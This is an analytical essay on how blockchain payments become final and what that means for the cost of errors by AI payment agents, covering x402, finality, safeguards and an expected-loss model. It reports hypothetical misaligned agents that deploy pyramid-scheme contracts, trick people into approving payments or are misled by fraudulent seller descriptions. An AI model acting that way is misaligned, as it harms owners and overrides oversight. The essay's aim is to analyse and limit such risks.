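# Irreversible blockchain settlement and the cost of AI agent errors

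## How a blockchain payment becomes final and how an AI agent makes one

A blockchain is a shared record of who holds which digital assets. Many computers keep matching copies of it, and no bank or other central operator runs it. Payments on a blockchain are generally final because no institution is in place to take the money back from the recipient once the network has accepted the payment. Card networks, banks and stock exchanges can undo some transactions, which limits the harm from some of the mistakes people make with money.

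The difference matters for AI because developers now give software its own means of payment. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, including payments, without a person approving each one. Its owner is the person or organisation whose money it spends. An agent error is an action that the agent was technically able to take but its owner did not intend, such as paying the wrong amount or the wrong party. People disagree about how much more such an error costs when nobody can undo it.

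Agents can pay by card as well as by blockchain. Mastercard, for example, lets them pay within limits the cardholder has set. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that cards are poorly suited to frequent tiny payments because each payment needs its own authorisation. However, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) think, in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that the crypto industry has shown that agent payments are feasible but has not yet shown, with numbers, that its payment systems are better than centralised ones.

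### From instruction to block

Suppose a freight company tells its agent to buy today's port-congestion data for no more than $10. The agent has a wallet, which is software that stores the private keys to a blockchain account and signs payments with them. The account holds USDC, a stablecoin, which is a blockchain token meant to keep the value of a currency, in this case the dollar.

An error can enter as early as the agent's search for a seller. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents find sellers through descriptions the sellers publish about themselves. A fraudster can publish a convincing description under a misspelt domain name, and the agent will then prepare a correctly formatted payment that goes to the wrong party even if every later step works correctly.

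Suppose the agent finds the genuine seller and requests the data. The seller's server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price, a token and an address to pay. This exchange follows x402, an open standard that lets websites charge software for individual requests, usually in stablecoins. According to the developer documentation of Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, the agent reads the requirements, picks a payment option, signs a payment message and repeats its request with the signature attached. Within the agent, the language model produces a tool call, a structured instruction such as "pay this address 10 USDC", and ordinary code passes it to the wallet, which does the signing.

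*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) traces agents' errors to hallucinated facts, faulty tool use and software bugs. In a payment, all of these produce wrong values in the same few fields of the tool call. The amount is especially easy to get wrong. USDC's ledger counts in millionths of a dollar, so $10 is entered as 10,000,000, and one extra zero makes it a valid payment of $100.

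The owner's best chance to stop a mistake comes after the tool call and before the signature. The wallet can enforce a budget or a list of approved recipients, or ask a person to confirm large payments. Some wallets are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold funds and move them only as their code allows. A limit written into such a wallet holds even if an attacker takes over the agent's computer, provided the agent's key cannot change the limit. In the example, a cap of $10 per payment would block the mistaken $100 payment, but not ten payments of $10 each unless the wallet also limits the total. Zhang and colleagues count such repetition among the main weaknesses of rules that apply to each payment separately.

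In the simplest arrangement, the agent's own software sends the signed payment to the network. Under x402, a third party usually does this. The documentation of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls this third party the facilitator. It checks the signature for the seller and submits the payment to the blockchain without holding the funds itself. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains that the signature covers a single transfer of a specific amount. The seller therefore cannot use it to draw more money later, which limits the damage to the one mistaken payment. But once the seller's side has the signature, it can collect that payment even if the agent is switched off.

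A broadcast payment waits in a queue until a computer that assembles blocks picks it up, and until then the owner can try to stop it. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, numbers each account's transactions and accepts only one per number, so a replacement with the same number and a higher fee can displace the original if it gets into a block first. The owner cannot use this method to replace an x402 payment that the facilitator submits from its own account. To stop that payment, the owner would have to move the money out of the wallet first or, where the token's contract allows it, cancel the authorisation.

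Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a payment can in theory be stopped until it is included in one. An owner who is not watching will not act in time, and people use agents so that they do not have to watch. In practice, most owners can stop a payment only before it is signed.

The wait can also cause an error, because an agent that sees no confirmation may conclude that the payment failed and pay again. The official x402 documentation describes an optional payment identifier that lets an agent repeat a request without paying twice.

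### What a valid signature proves

Before a payment enters the record, the network's computers check it. *Bitcoin* (2008), by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, introduced the design that most later blockchains build on. In that design, the computers accept a block only if every transaction in it is valid and its coins have not already been spent. A valid signature shows that someone or something used the account's private key to sign this exact message, and that nobody has altered the message since. The computers do not check whether the owner wanted to pay $10 or $100, or whether a fraudster had given the agent false instructions.

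Allen and colleagues class blockchains as "trusted computers", machines that give strong assurance that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. They list the earlier step, from a person's intention to a program, as a separate place where trust can fail. In the freight company's case, the blockchain guarantees that an instruction to pay $100 results in a payment of $100, but the mistake happened before the blockchain carried out the instruction.

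A bank payment can also be authorised without being what the customer intended, but banks employ people who can investigate it afterwards. A blockchain has no such staff, and its ledger is of limited help to an investigator. Zhang and colleagues observe that it shows that a transfer occurred, but not why, or which component in the chain of user, agent and service was responsible.

One proposal is to record the owner's approved limits on the blockchain and check each payment against them, though no mainstream system has adopted it. These checks would prevent some errors but not all. For example, a payment of $9.50 for the wrong port's data would still pass a limit of "no more than $10 for port data".

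### Probabilistic, economic and legal finality

Settlement is the step that completes a payment and transfers ownership of the asset to the recipient. Finality is the point after which nobody can revoke the payment, under either the system's rules or the law. Blockchains differ in how they reach finality.

Nakamoto wanted payments that were "computationally impractical to reverse" because when a payer can reverse a payment, someone has to mediate disputes, which costs money, and sellers have to be wary of their customers. Buyers would protect themselves through escrow, which holds the payment until the agreed conditions are met.

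Bitcoin's finality is a matter of probability. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a computational puzzle, and the network treats the longest chain of blocks as the true record. A payer who wants the money back can secretly build a rival chain that leaves the payment out, and publish it if it overtakes the public one. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power, *p* = 1 − *q* everyone else's share, and *z* the number of blocks added on top of the one that contains the payment. While the honest miners add those *z* blocks, the attacker can expect to have built λ = *zq*/*p*. Nakamoto's probability that the attacker ever catches up is

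$$P = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{z}\frac{\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\left(1-\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{z-k}\right)$$

The sum runs over the possible amounts of progress, *k*, that the attacker has made, and weights each by the chance of never closing the remaining gap. For an attacker with 10% of the computing power and a payment with five blocks on top of it, the expected progress is 5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.56 of a block, and *P* is 0.0009137, roughly one chance in 1,100. (Wallets that count the payment's own block would show six confirmations.) After only one block, *P* is about 20%. Bitcoin blocks arrive around every ten minutes, so the drop takes less than an hour on average. The result depends heavily on the attacker's computing power. With 30% of the total, the attacker's chance after five blocks is still nearly 18%, and the recipient would have to wait for 24 blocks to get it below one in a thousand.

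This gives the owner of an agent that has made a mistaken payment no chance of getting the money back. The formula describes a payer who uses mining hardware to try to cheat the recipient. An honest owner would have to reverse the payment the same way but has no such hardware, so *q* is zero, and *P* is zero from the first further block onwards.

Ethereum adds an economic guarantee. Instead of miners, it has validators, who deposit ether, the network's currency, as a stake and vote on which blocks belong to the record. According to Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to speed up Ethereum's finality, validators holding at least two-thirds of the stake must vote for a checkpoint in the chain, and a second round of voting then makes it final. Each round takes 32 slots of 12 seconds, so the two rounds take at least 768 seconds. A typical transaction also waits half a round for the next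 checkpoint, which brings the average time to finality to 960 seconds, or 16 minutes.

Reversing a finalised payment would require a second, conflicting history that also has two-thirds of the stake behind it. The two groups of validators behind these histories must overlap by at least one-third of the stake, and the protocol destroys the deposits of those in the overlap because they signed contradictory votes. Edgington puts the minimum loss at almost 13 million ether. Validators held 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), which raises the minimum to about 14.6 million, a third of the total. If less than a third of the stake is hostile, two conflicting final histories cannot arise unless Ethereum's community collectively decides to rewrite the record.

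The 16 minutes before a payment becomes final give an owner little chance to undo a mistake. The most recent 63 to 95 blocks are not yet final, and network trouble occasionally removes a few of them from the chain. But the payments in them usually return to the queue and enter another block, as Edgington notes, so a mistaken payment would usually still go through. Recipients often do not wait for finality. A newer confirmation rule lets them treat a block as safe after about 13 seconds when the network is running smoothly, though this assurance is not backed by the threat of forfeited deposits. Ethereum's developers hope eventually to reduce the time to finality to around ten seconds, which would take very little protection away from owners.

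Legal finality, unlike either of these, is a rule of law about when a transfer binds everyone, including the creditors of a participant who goes bankrupt. For example, the European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects transfer orders in designated payment and securities systems from being unwound in an insolvency. Even when a ledger entry is technically permanent, the law can require the recipient to return the money, as many legal systems do when someone receives a payment by mistake. The recipient complies with such a court order by making a new payment, which leaves the original entry unchanged. Finding the recipient is difficult because a blockchain address is derived from a cryptographic key and carries no name.

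Finality of any kind also doesn't guarantee that the buyer got what it paid for. The freight company's $10 payment can be irreversible even if the data file turns out to be empty.

### Reversal, compensation and freeze

People who say a payment "can be undone" may mean any of several remedies, and the remedy affects who bears the loss.

A payment is reversed when the money returns from the recipient to the payer, even if the original entry stays on the ledger. According to Coinbase's documentation, x402 payments are irreversible once executed, but a seller can refund a buyer by sending a new USDC transfer. The buyer has no way to force this refund. With a card payment, the buyer's bank can return the money through a chargeback, usually at the seller's expense, without relying on the seller's goodwill.

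In compensation, a third party repays the payer and the original transaction stands. For example, a bank may reimburse a defrauded customer from its own funds, or an insurer may pay a claim. The payer may not notice any difference from a reversal, but the recipient still has the money and the bank or insurer bears the loss, so compensation shifts the cost of an agent's error without reducing it.

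Marino and Juels stress how hard blockchain transactions are to halt, but they acknowledge that the smart contracts behind stablecoins let issuers freeze tokens and in some cases confiscate them. If an issuer freezes the freight company's mistaken $100, the recipient cannot move it, but the company does not get it back until someone with the authority to return it does so. The issuer must also freeze the tokens before the recipient exchanges them for something else. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so they can be frozen only if they reach an exchange or another company that holds the recipient's keys.

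## The case that finality makes agent errors a new kind of harm

A position paper by Marino and Juels, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, presents the most developed case that finality makes agent errors much worse. Marino and Juels know that issuers can freeze some tokens, but they still conclude that giving agents access to cryptocurrency could create "categorically new vectors of AI harm".

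Their running example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent writes a pyramid scheme, which pays earlier participants with later participants' money, and publishes it on a blockchain as a smart contract. No hacker is involved, but the agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues its goal in a way its owner would not have wanted. The argument is also meant to cover simpler mistakes, such as the freight company's extra zero, and criminals who use agents on purpose.

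### How the argument runs

Marino and Juels start from four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no authority can block a valid transaction, so an agent with a key can spend without anyone's permission. Immutability makes payments final and smart contract code unchangeable. Pseudonymity means that accounts have addresses instead of names. Trustlessness means that the parties to a transaction do not need to trust each other, because a smart contract pays out automatically once its conditions are met.

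Some of these properties matter more for crime than for honest mistakes. Marino and Juels mostly discuss pseudonymity as cover for the agent, since investigators may be unable to trace a scam to the software that wrote it, or even to tell that software wrote it. But when an agent overpays by mistake, its owner knows whose agent did it and may not know who has the money. Marino and Juels worry about trustless transactions because an agent could use them to hire criminals, for example by publishing a contract that pays a bounty for an assassination. The harm to an honest owner is smaller, in that a contract will pay out on conditions the agent got wrong even if the owner has since noticed the mistake.

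In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) points out that a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, while a blockchain executes a given instruction the same way every time. An agent that handled a payment correctly in testing may therefore get it wrong later. Agents also act quickly. Algithami warns that a manipulated agent could drain a wallet before a person could step in, and an agent that misread a price could do the same.

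The argument depends on both the agent's speed and the blockchain's immutability. Someone about to send money to the wrong account may notice in time, and if not, the bank may be able to help afterwards. An agent can act too quickly for its owner to catch the mistake, and no bank can reverse a transfer on an immutable blockchain. Marino and Juels argue that once money has gone to the wrong address, nobody has the power to bring it back, whether the agent blundered, was misaligned or worked for a thief. Better security is therefore only a partial remedy, because an agent can misplace a decimal point without being hacked.

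They sort the resulting harms under three headings. Autonomy covers what agents can do because nobody can stop or undo their actions. This includes mistaken transfers, on-chain fraud, and innocent-looking steps such as ordinary trading to pay for the computing power a later attack needs. Anonymity covers harm that continues because nobody can identify the agent behind it, and Automaticity covers the collaborators an agent can attract with guaranteed payment. An honest owner's losses fall almost entirely under Autonomy.

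### Contracts that outlast the agent

A harmful smart contract can keep doing damage, whereas a mistaken payment does damage only once. Marino and Juels expect agents that deploy such contracts to leave a "long tail" of irreversible harm. This part of their argument is the most likely to describe a new kind of harm.

When an agent deploys a contract, it places the code at an address on the blockchain, and the network's computers run that code whenever someone sends the contract a transaction. The contract therefore keeps accepting money under the same rules after the owner deletes the agent, even if those rules are fraudulent or contain a bug. A web host can take down a scam website and a bank can close the scammer's account, but a blockchain has no equivalent of either.

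The creator usually cannot remove the contract either. Ethereum has an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT, which used to delete a contract if the creator had included it in the code. *EIP-6780* (Ballet, Buterin and Feist, 2023), which Ethereum adopted in 2024, changed the instruction so that it sends the contract's ether elsewhere but leaves the code in place unless it runs in the same transaction that created the contract.

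Marino and Juels cite Forsage, a pyramid scheme that people, not agents, launched on Ethereum in January 2020. In *Forsage* (2021), Kell, Yousaf, Juels and colleagues followed the money through the scheme's contract for nearly a year. About 1.04 million addresses took part, and more than 88% of them lost money, for a total of 305,785 ether. The contract passed each new payment to earlier participants within the same transaction, so it never held money that a court could have seized. The Philippine securities regulator began issuing warnings in June 2020 and later ordered the scheme to stop, but Forsage replied that it was outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Kell and colleagues concluded that the warnings had little apparent effect. In August 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged eleven people over the scheme, which by then had raised more than $300 million.

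The contract had help from Forsage's founders and hired promoters, and the SEC alleged that the defendants kept advertising Forsage after regulators had told them to stop. Almost 99% of the participants' accounts had never made a transaction before Forsage launched. These were mostly newcomers who are unlikely to have found the contract's address without the marketing. When an owner switches off an agent, any advertising it was doing also stops.

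A pyramid scheme pays its members to recruit, so they still have a reason to do it after its creator has gone. Software can also do some of the promotion. When Kell and colleagues ran a bot detector on tweets about Forsage, it attributed roughly 47% of them to likely bots. A contract that rewards recruitment could therefore keep causing harm for a long time. A broken contract that nobody has a reason to advertise will probably stop causing harm sooner, unless people already rely on it.

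### Developers and researchers with the same worry

*Coinvisor* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that helps people analyse cryptocurrency investments. It fetches prices, traces large transfers and checks smart contract code for flaws, but it cannot trade. Chen and colleagues left trading out because the model might misread a complex command, and a mistaken trade "cannot be undone". Users make every transaction themselves, and the team plans to add trading once safer methods exist.

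Their test results give some support to this caution. They trained the underlying model to consult more of its tools for each question, then compared its choices with those of two experts on 500 queries. After training, the model made on average 39% of the tool calls the experts made, up from 28%, but the share of its own calls that matched the experts' fell from 84% to 82%. Chen and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile, and for analysis it is, because an unnecessary price lookup does almost no harm. If the trained model's calls had been payments, nearly one in five would have been a payment the experts did not make.

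Still, the team did not test whether an agent would trade worse than its users do. An investor who acts on the chatbot's advice has to enter the trade by hand and may also mistype the amount.

In *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain*, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) treat honest mistakes as a separate risk from attacks. They put erroneous behaviour first among six threats from agents that interact with blockchains. Even a slightly ambiguous instruction can lead an agent to move money its owner meant to keep, and the loss can be permanent because the transaction is irreversible. They give no figures for how often this happens. They also warn that people who trust agents too much stop watching them, which is worse when a mistake noticed late cannot be undone.

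Algithami goes further and calls connecting agents to blockchains a "uniquely dangerous problem". The survey supports this by comparing a blockchain transaction, where an error can lose money permanently, with a request to an ordinary web service such as a weather lookup, where an error does little harm. But owners don't choose between these two tasks, so it is more useful to compare a blockchain payment with the same agent making the same payment by card or bank transfer.

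Two of Algithami's other points hold up in that comparison. A bank can cancel a card, whereas anyone who holds the key to a simple blockchain account has full control of the money in it. Pending transactions are also often public, so other traders can spot an agent's badly priced order and profit from it before it settles, which can make the error more expensive.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that errors by agents with financial authority can directly cause losses, but they still consider blockchains a compelling basis for automated payments between agents.

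### Objections and replies

Marino and Juels raise several objections to their own position and accept that many are reasonable. Irreversibility has exceptions, because Ethereum's community has rolled back transactions at least once and some contracts include "escape hatches", built-in ways to change or undo them. Exchanges can identify customers who swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. The underlying AI problems may also be exaggerated or solvable, in which case agents would rarely do anything that needed undoing.

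Elsewhere in the paper they argue that these controls have gaps. Agents could learn to avoid the exchanges, and stablecoins make that easier because people increasingly spend them directly. They add that money launderers use stablecoins more and more, even though issuers can freeze them. This reply is stronger for crime than for error, because a launderer plans around a freeze, while a stranger who receives $100 by accident may leave it where it is or even send it back. The owner would still have to notice the mistake quickly and persuade an issuer to act over $100.

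Marino and Juels had worked on escape hatches, which are ways to alter or undo a smart contract, long before agents had wallets. In June 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In response, Marino argued in a Hacking Distributed blog post, *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016), that contracts will sometimes fail to reflect their creators' intentions and should therefore include escape hatches. In *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (2016), Marino and Juels observed that contract law's traditional tools for altering and undoing contracts often fail on smart contracts, and proposed standards for new tools. Escape hatches are harder to rely on with agents, because a hatch has to be in the code before deployment and an agent that publishes a contract by mistake may well have left it out.

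Another possible objection is that these harms are old and only the actor is new. People built Forsage and people send money to wrong addresses, and their blockchain payments are just as final. Marino and Juels could best reply by pointing to accountability. The SEC could identify and charge Forsage's founders and promoters, but investigators might find nobody behind a contract written by an untraceable agent. That reply does not apply to the freight company, whose agent has a known owner. In its case the harm differs only in degree, because an agent can make more payments than a person, faster and with less checking.

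### What the argument needs

For ordinary payment errors, then, the argument depends on how much money finality costs the owner. It rests on three premises, and Marino and Juels support none of them with figures.

The case first assumes that conventional finance returns much of the money lost to errors. Marino and Juels say that conventional transactions can "often" be reversed, for example when the amount or recipient is wrong. That describes what is possible, but payers could get back much less in practice. If banks recover only a small part of the money customers send to wrong accounts, an agent's owner gives up little by using a blockchain instead.

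The argument also holds only if people recover little of what they lose on blockchains. Marino and Juels write that no entity can undo a mistaken transfer, which is too strong given the exceptions they concede. It would be enough for their argument if freezes, rollbacks and voluntary refunds together recovered only a small share of the losses.

Lastly, the case holds only if safeguards placed before or around the payment fail to close the gap. The paper's own research proposals could eventually undermine its conclusion. Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, and to test whether other agents can obtain it unaided. They suggest spending limits, trial environments, transactions that need several signatures, and closer monitoring of agents' accounts. They also propose human approval for unusual payments, but warn that an agent might trick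 people into approving them. If these measures stopped nearly all errors before settlement, finality would add little to the expected loss. Marino and Juels also list reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts that agents create, which would remove some of the finality. They stress that many of these safeguards must be in place before an agent gets access to a blockchain.

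## The case for final payments with limits set in advance

Supporters of final payments accept that agents will make mistakes, but think owners can limit the damage beforehand more cheaply than banks can repair it afterwards. The freight company would give its agent access to only as much money as the company could afford to lose. Gong (2026) calls this approach "bounded autonomy" in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, and argues that agents become more valuable as people find more actions they can safely delegate, rather than as agents gain more freedom.

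### What reversibility costs

The argument for final payments predates AI agents. In 2008, Nakamoto pointed out that the cost of settling disputes makes very small payments impractical. Suppose one in a thousand buyers of a 3-cent data query disputes the charge, and each dispute costs $15 in staff time. Disputes then cost an average of 1.5 cents per sale, half the price.

Nakamoto also thought that sellers should be able to take irreversible payments for services that cannot be returned. The freight company, for example, cannot return port-congestion data that its agent has already read, so if it can reverse the payment, it can get the data for free. Sellers who fear such reversals ask their customers for more information than they would otherwise need.

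Merchants report that many disputes are false. When a buyer makes a genuine purchase, keeps the goods and disputes the charge, the card industry calls it "friendly fraud" or "first-party misuse". According to Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026), a survey of more than 250 merchants put friendly fraud at 43.8% of chargebacks. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *MRC Vegas 2026* reports that in another survey, of more than 1,200 online merchants in 37 countries, 64% said first-party misuse had increased.

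Both surveys rely on merchants' own accounts, and Chargebacks911, which ran the first, sells chargeback services. The card network Visa also counts unintentional cases as friendly fraud, and these could include customers who forgot a purchase. Even by the merchants' figures, most chargebacks were not friendly fraud, and final payments would take chargebacks away from those buyers too.

Honest customers bear some of the cost of disputes. FF News' *72% of Merchants Report Increase in Chargebacks* describes a 2024 survey, also by Chargebacks911, in which many retailers said they were raising prices to cover that cost.

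Agents could make false disputes harder to detect. An owner who regrets a purchase could blame the agent, and the seller could not check what the owner had wanted. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds that agents may soon pay other agents thousands of times an hour, and that there is no settled way to reverse these payments. If one agent pays a second, and the second has already paid a third, refunding the first payment leaves the second agent's owner with the loss.

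### Purchases too small for a card

Many things agents buy cost very little. Firecrawl, for example, charges one cent per query to collect data from websites, according to *The honest number behind AI agent payments* by a16z crypto, an investor in crypto companies. *Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's study for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, compares such prices with a fixed card fee of roughly 30 cents. On a 3-cent weather query, the fee would be ten times the price. Settling a stablecoin payment on one of the cheaper blockchain networks costs about a hundredth of a cent.

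Keyrock counted 176 million payments through x402, the web payment standard, worth just over $73 million in total, or about 41 cents each. MetaTrader's *Crypto Payments Go Autonomous As AI Agents Execute 176M Transactions* dates the payments to between May 2025 and April 2026 and gives an average of 31 cents, which does not match the totals. The median was between 1 and 10 cents, and 76% of payments were below the 30-cent card fee, but a few larger payments pulled the average up.

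Other counts give lower averages. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. Visa and the data company Artemis excluded test payments and wash trading, in which people pay themselves to inflate activity. That left 109.6 million payments totaling $15.0 million, or about 14 cents each.

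An ordinary script leaves the same record on the blockchain as an AI agent, so it is unclear how many of these payments came from agents. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total to $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents. Hodge's tests may miss agents that keep buying the same service at the same price, but the market is probably small even so.

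Sellers can keep fees low without making payments final. A seller could take $20 by card and deduct one cent per query, so that 2,000 queries incur a single card fee. Firecrawl and similar sellers accept cards, as a16z crypto acknowledges, but x402 lets an agent try a service once without an account or subscription. Finality helps sellers most with these one-time buyers, who have no account to suspend and no future business to lose if they reverse a payment.

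### Controls before the signature

The simplest control is to keep little money in the agent's wallet. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes developers who give an agent an allowance in USDC to spend without approval for each purchase. The balance limits the loss from every kind of payment error, including kinds the owner didn't foresee.

Refills weaken that limit. Grigera Naón reports an analysis by the blockchain data company Chainalysis in which around 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. If a script refills the wallet automatically, the agent can lose the original balance and every refill until somebody notices. A small balance also does little to protect other people, because an agent with only enough money to pay the network fee can still publish a harmful smart contract of the kind Marino and Juels fear.

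Spending caps limit how fast an agent can lose money. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) specifies a system in which ordinary code, not a language model, checks each payment against eight rules before signing it. The rules cover the payment's size, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of action, whether it is a first payment, the balance that would remain and the total spent. In Wang's example policy, the agent may spend up to 100 units at a time, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. An agent that keeps making the same mistake could lose 500 units before an owner who checks daily finds out, or 2,000 if the owner checks weekly.

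If a cap has 100 units left and two requests for 60 arrive together, both could pass a simple check. Wang's code prevents this by setting the money aside in the same step as the check. But it caps each token separately, so an owner who allows $500 a day in each of three stablecoins has allowed $1,500 a day in total. A cap also doesn't stop the freight company's agent from buying data for the wrong port at a price within the limit.

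An allow-list, which names the recipients an agent may pay, would block payments to the fraudster with a misspelt domain name, that company's other problem. But it can allow a payment to an approved recipient on the wrong blockchain. Many blockchains use Ethereum's address format, so an address on one is also valid on the others. Suppose the company approves two sellers under one policy, the first paid in USDC on the Base blockchain and the second in USDC on Polygon. Wang's code checks the recipient and the blockchain against separate lists, so it would also approve a payment to the first seller on Polygon.

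If that seller uses an ordinary private key, it controls the same address on both blockchains and can send the money back. If the address belongs to a smart contract wallet that exists only on Base, the money may be stuck. The company could avoid the problem by giving each seller a separate policy that names a single blockchain. It would also have to delete any older, broader policy, because the system approves any payment that satisfies at least one active policy.

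A strict allow-list also prevents an agent from trying new sellers, and the ability to do so is much of the appeal of x402. Wang's system can send the first payment under each policy to a person for review, but this rule doesn't cover the first payment to each new recipient. If a policy covers many sellers, the owner would review one payment and the agent could then pay the other sellers without review.

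Wang's eight rules do not include simulation, which means running a proposed transaction on a copy of the current ledger to see what it would change. Simulation is most useful for smart contracts, whose effects are hard to predict from the instruction alone. It could show that a trade would return $100 of tokens for $1,000, or that a contract would gain permission to withdraw more money later. But the ledger can change before the real transaction goes through, for instance if another trader moves the price. Traders guard against this by writing into the trade a minimum return below which it fails.

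Simulation adds little for a simple transfer. It would correctly predict that $100 will leave the freight company's account, but the wallet would need some other record to check that amount against the $10 price. With x402, the wallet can compare the payment with the seller's quote. That would catch the agent's extra zero, but not a seller who quotes $100 for $10 of data.

A wallet can also require a second signature, so that one faulty agent or stolen key can't move money alone. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors will get past both. But two agents built on the same model and reading the same fraudulent description are likely to make the same mistake, so the second signature may add almost no protection. In Wang's system, the buyer's and seller's agents can both sign the terms of a deal. This prevents either from changing the terms later, but a seller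 has little reason to reject a price that is ten times too high.

Human review can catch mistakes that fixed rules cannot, but only if the payment reaches a person. In Wang's system, a payment that fails the rules goes into a queue with the reason it failed. The owner can approve, reject or change it. By default the request expires after 30 minutes, so if the owner is away, the purchase is delayed but no money is lost. A payment for the wrong port's data breaks no rule, so it never enters the queue and the owner doesn't review it.

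Reviewers also get tired. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves 36 seconds for each, and warns that owners may start approving them without looking. Hodge observes that in an ordinary x402 payment nothing happens between the agent's signature and the facilitator's broadcast, so there is no step at which a review queue could hold the payment. An owner can put a queue before the signature, as Wang does, but a 10-cent purchase is hardly worth a person's time.

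Wang has not yet published results. The planned test would count the system as secure if it blocks at least 90% of 1,000 unauthorised requests, but about 950 of these break one of the rules by design. All 500 legitimate requests follow the rules, so code that applied its rules correctly would pass. The test can reveal bugs in the code, but not how many of the mistakes agents really make would break a rule.

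### Limits the agent cannot change

A cap limits the owner's loss only if something other than the agent enforces it. If the owner just writes "never spend more than $10" in the agent's instructions, enforcement depends on the same model whose mistakes the cap is meant to limit.

Wang states that the system's guarantee is void if an agent can reach the signing function directly. The design therefore puts the rules and the signing keys together in a separate program. That program reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because a faulty agent might describe a $100 payment as a $10 one. If it cannot read a payment, it refers that payment to a person. It also keeps the spending records where the agent cannot edit them, and changes a limit only when it receives a message signed by the owner.

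The blockchain can also enforce some limits, through token allowances as well as smart contract wallets. Zhang and colleagues describe token allowances, in which a token's own contract lets an agent spend up to a set amount from the owner's account. A standard allowance restricts only who may spend and how much, not where the money goes. A smart contract wallet can apply more detailed rules, such as a limit on how often the agent pays.

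Even a well-enforced limit applies only to future payments. In Wang's system, the owner can stop all signing at once, but doing so does not recall payments the agent has already signed or cancel allowances already granted on the blockchain.

### Trading and treasury work

Although most agent payments are tiny, larger ones account for most of the money. In Keyrock's count, half of the payments were for 10 cents or less, and that half accounted for at most $8.8 million of the $73 million total. Harvey expects larger sums to move onto blockchains as safeguards improve, but thinks agents probably should not have unsupervised access to users' funds until they stop hallucinating.

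Caps work less well as payments become larger and more varied, because a cap has to be at least as high as the largest payment the owner wants to allow. For an agent that buys data at 1 to 10 cents a query, a 50-cent cap allows every normal payment and limits any single mistake to 50 cents. A treasury agent, which manages a company's cash, might pay invoices from $5,000 to $2 million. It needs a cap of $2 million, which would let it pay $1.5 million on a $150,000 invoice. The company could set a lower cap for each supplier or have software match each payment to its invoice, but either works only if the company knows the right amount in advance.

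Trading losses are even harder to limit, because they depend on the price as well as the amount. An agent that sells $10,000 of tokens for $1,000 stays within a $10,000 cap. The owner could add a rule against trades more than 2% away from the market price, but an agent that traded its whole balance 100 times and lost 1% each time would obey that rule and still lose about 63% of its money. A limit on total trading would reduce these losses but also restrict profitable trading.

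Blocking a payment can be expensive too. Crypto loans usually require the borrower to deposit other tokens as security, and the lending contract can sell those tokens if their value falls too far. An agent trying to deposit more tokens before that happens may not be able to wait 30 minutes for a reviewer. Wang's example policy allows automatic payments only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., so if the price fell at midnight, the agent would need someone awake to approve the payment.

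## How an undo path changes the expected cost of an error

How much finality costs an owner depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much each mistake loses, and how much of that money the owner could otherwise get back. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is an error, *L* the money the error loses, and *R* the recovery rate, which is the share of the lost money that the payer gets back. Let *k* be the average cost of pursuing a claim. The owner's expected loss per payment is then

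$$p \times \bigl(L \times (1-R) + k\bigr)$$

### How much finality multiplies a loss

Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 payments and loses $1,000 on each error. Its owner notices 90% of the errors early enough to make a claim and gets back 90% of the money on those, so *R* is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow. Leaving out the cost of claims, the owner expects to lose 19 cents per payment. If nobody can undo a payment, the expected loss is $1.00, about 5.3 times as much.

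In general, removing the undo path multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − *R*), where *R* is the share of losses that owners would have recovered. The multiplier is 2 if they would have recovered half, 10 for 90%, and 100 for 99%. The loss stays the same if they would have recovered nothing.

Owners who rely on agents may recover less than people who pay by hand, because they are not watching. If the owner in the example notices only half of the errors in time, *R* falls to 0.45 and the multiplier to 1.8. The multiplier falls because inattention makes reversible payments riskier. It also falls if freezes and voluntary refunds return some of the money sent by blockchain. If they returned 10%, the owner would lose 90 cents per payment, or 4.7 times the original 19 cents.

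The cost of claims matters most for small payments. If a claim costs $20 in staff time and recovers 90% of the money, it isn't worth making for a loss below about $22. Most x402 payments are for less than 30 cents, so the agents' owners would give up almost nothing by accepting irreversible payments, unless claims were automatic or one claim could cover thousands of identical errors.

### When it pays to review a payment

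An owner can also spend money on preventing errors. Suppose a human review costs *c* and catches a share *s* of errors. On average it saves *p* × *s* × *L* × (1 − *R*), again leaving out claim costs, so it is worth doing when

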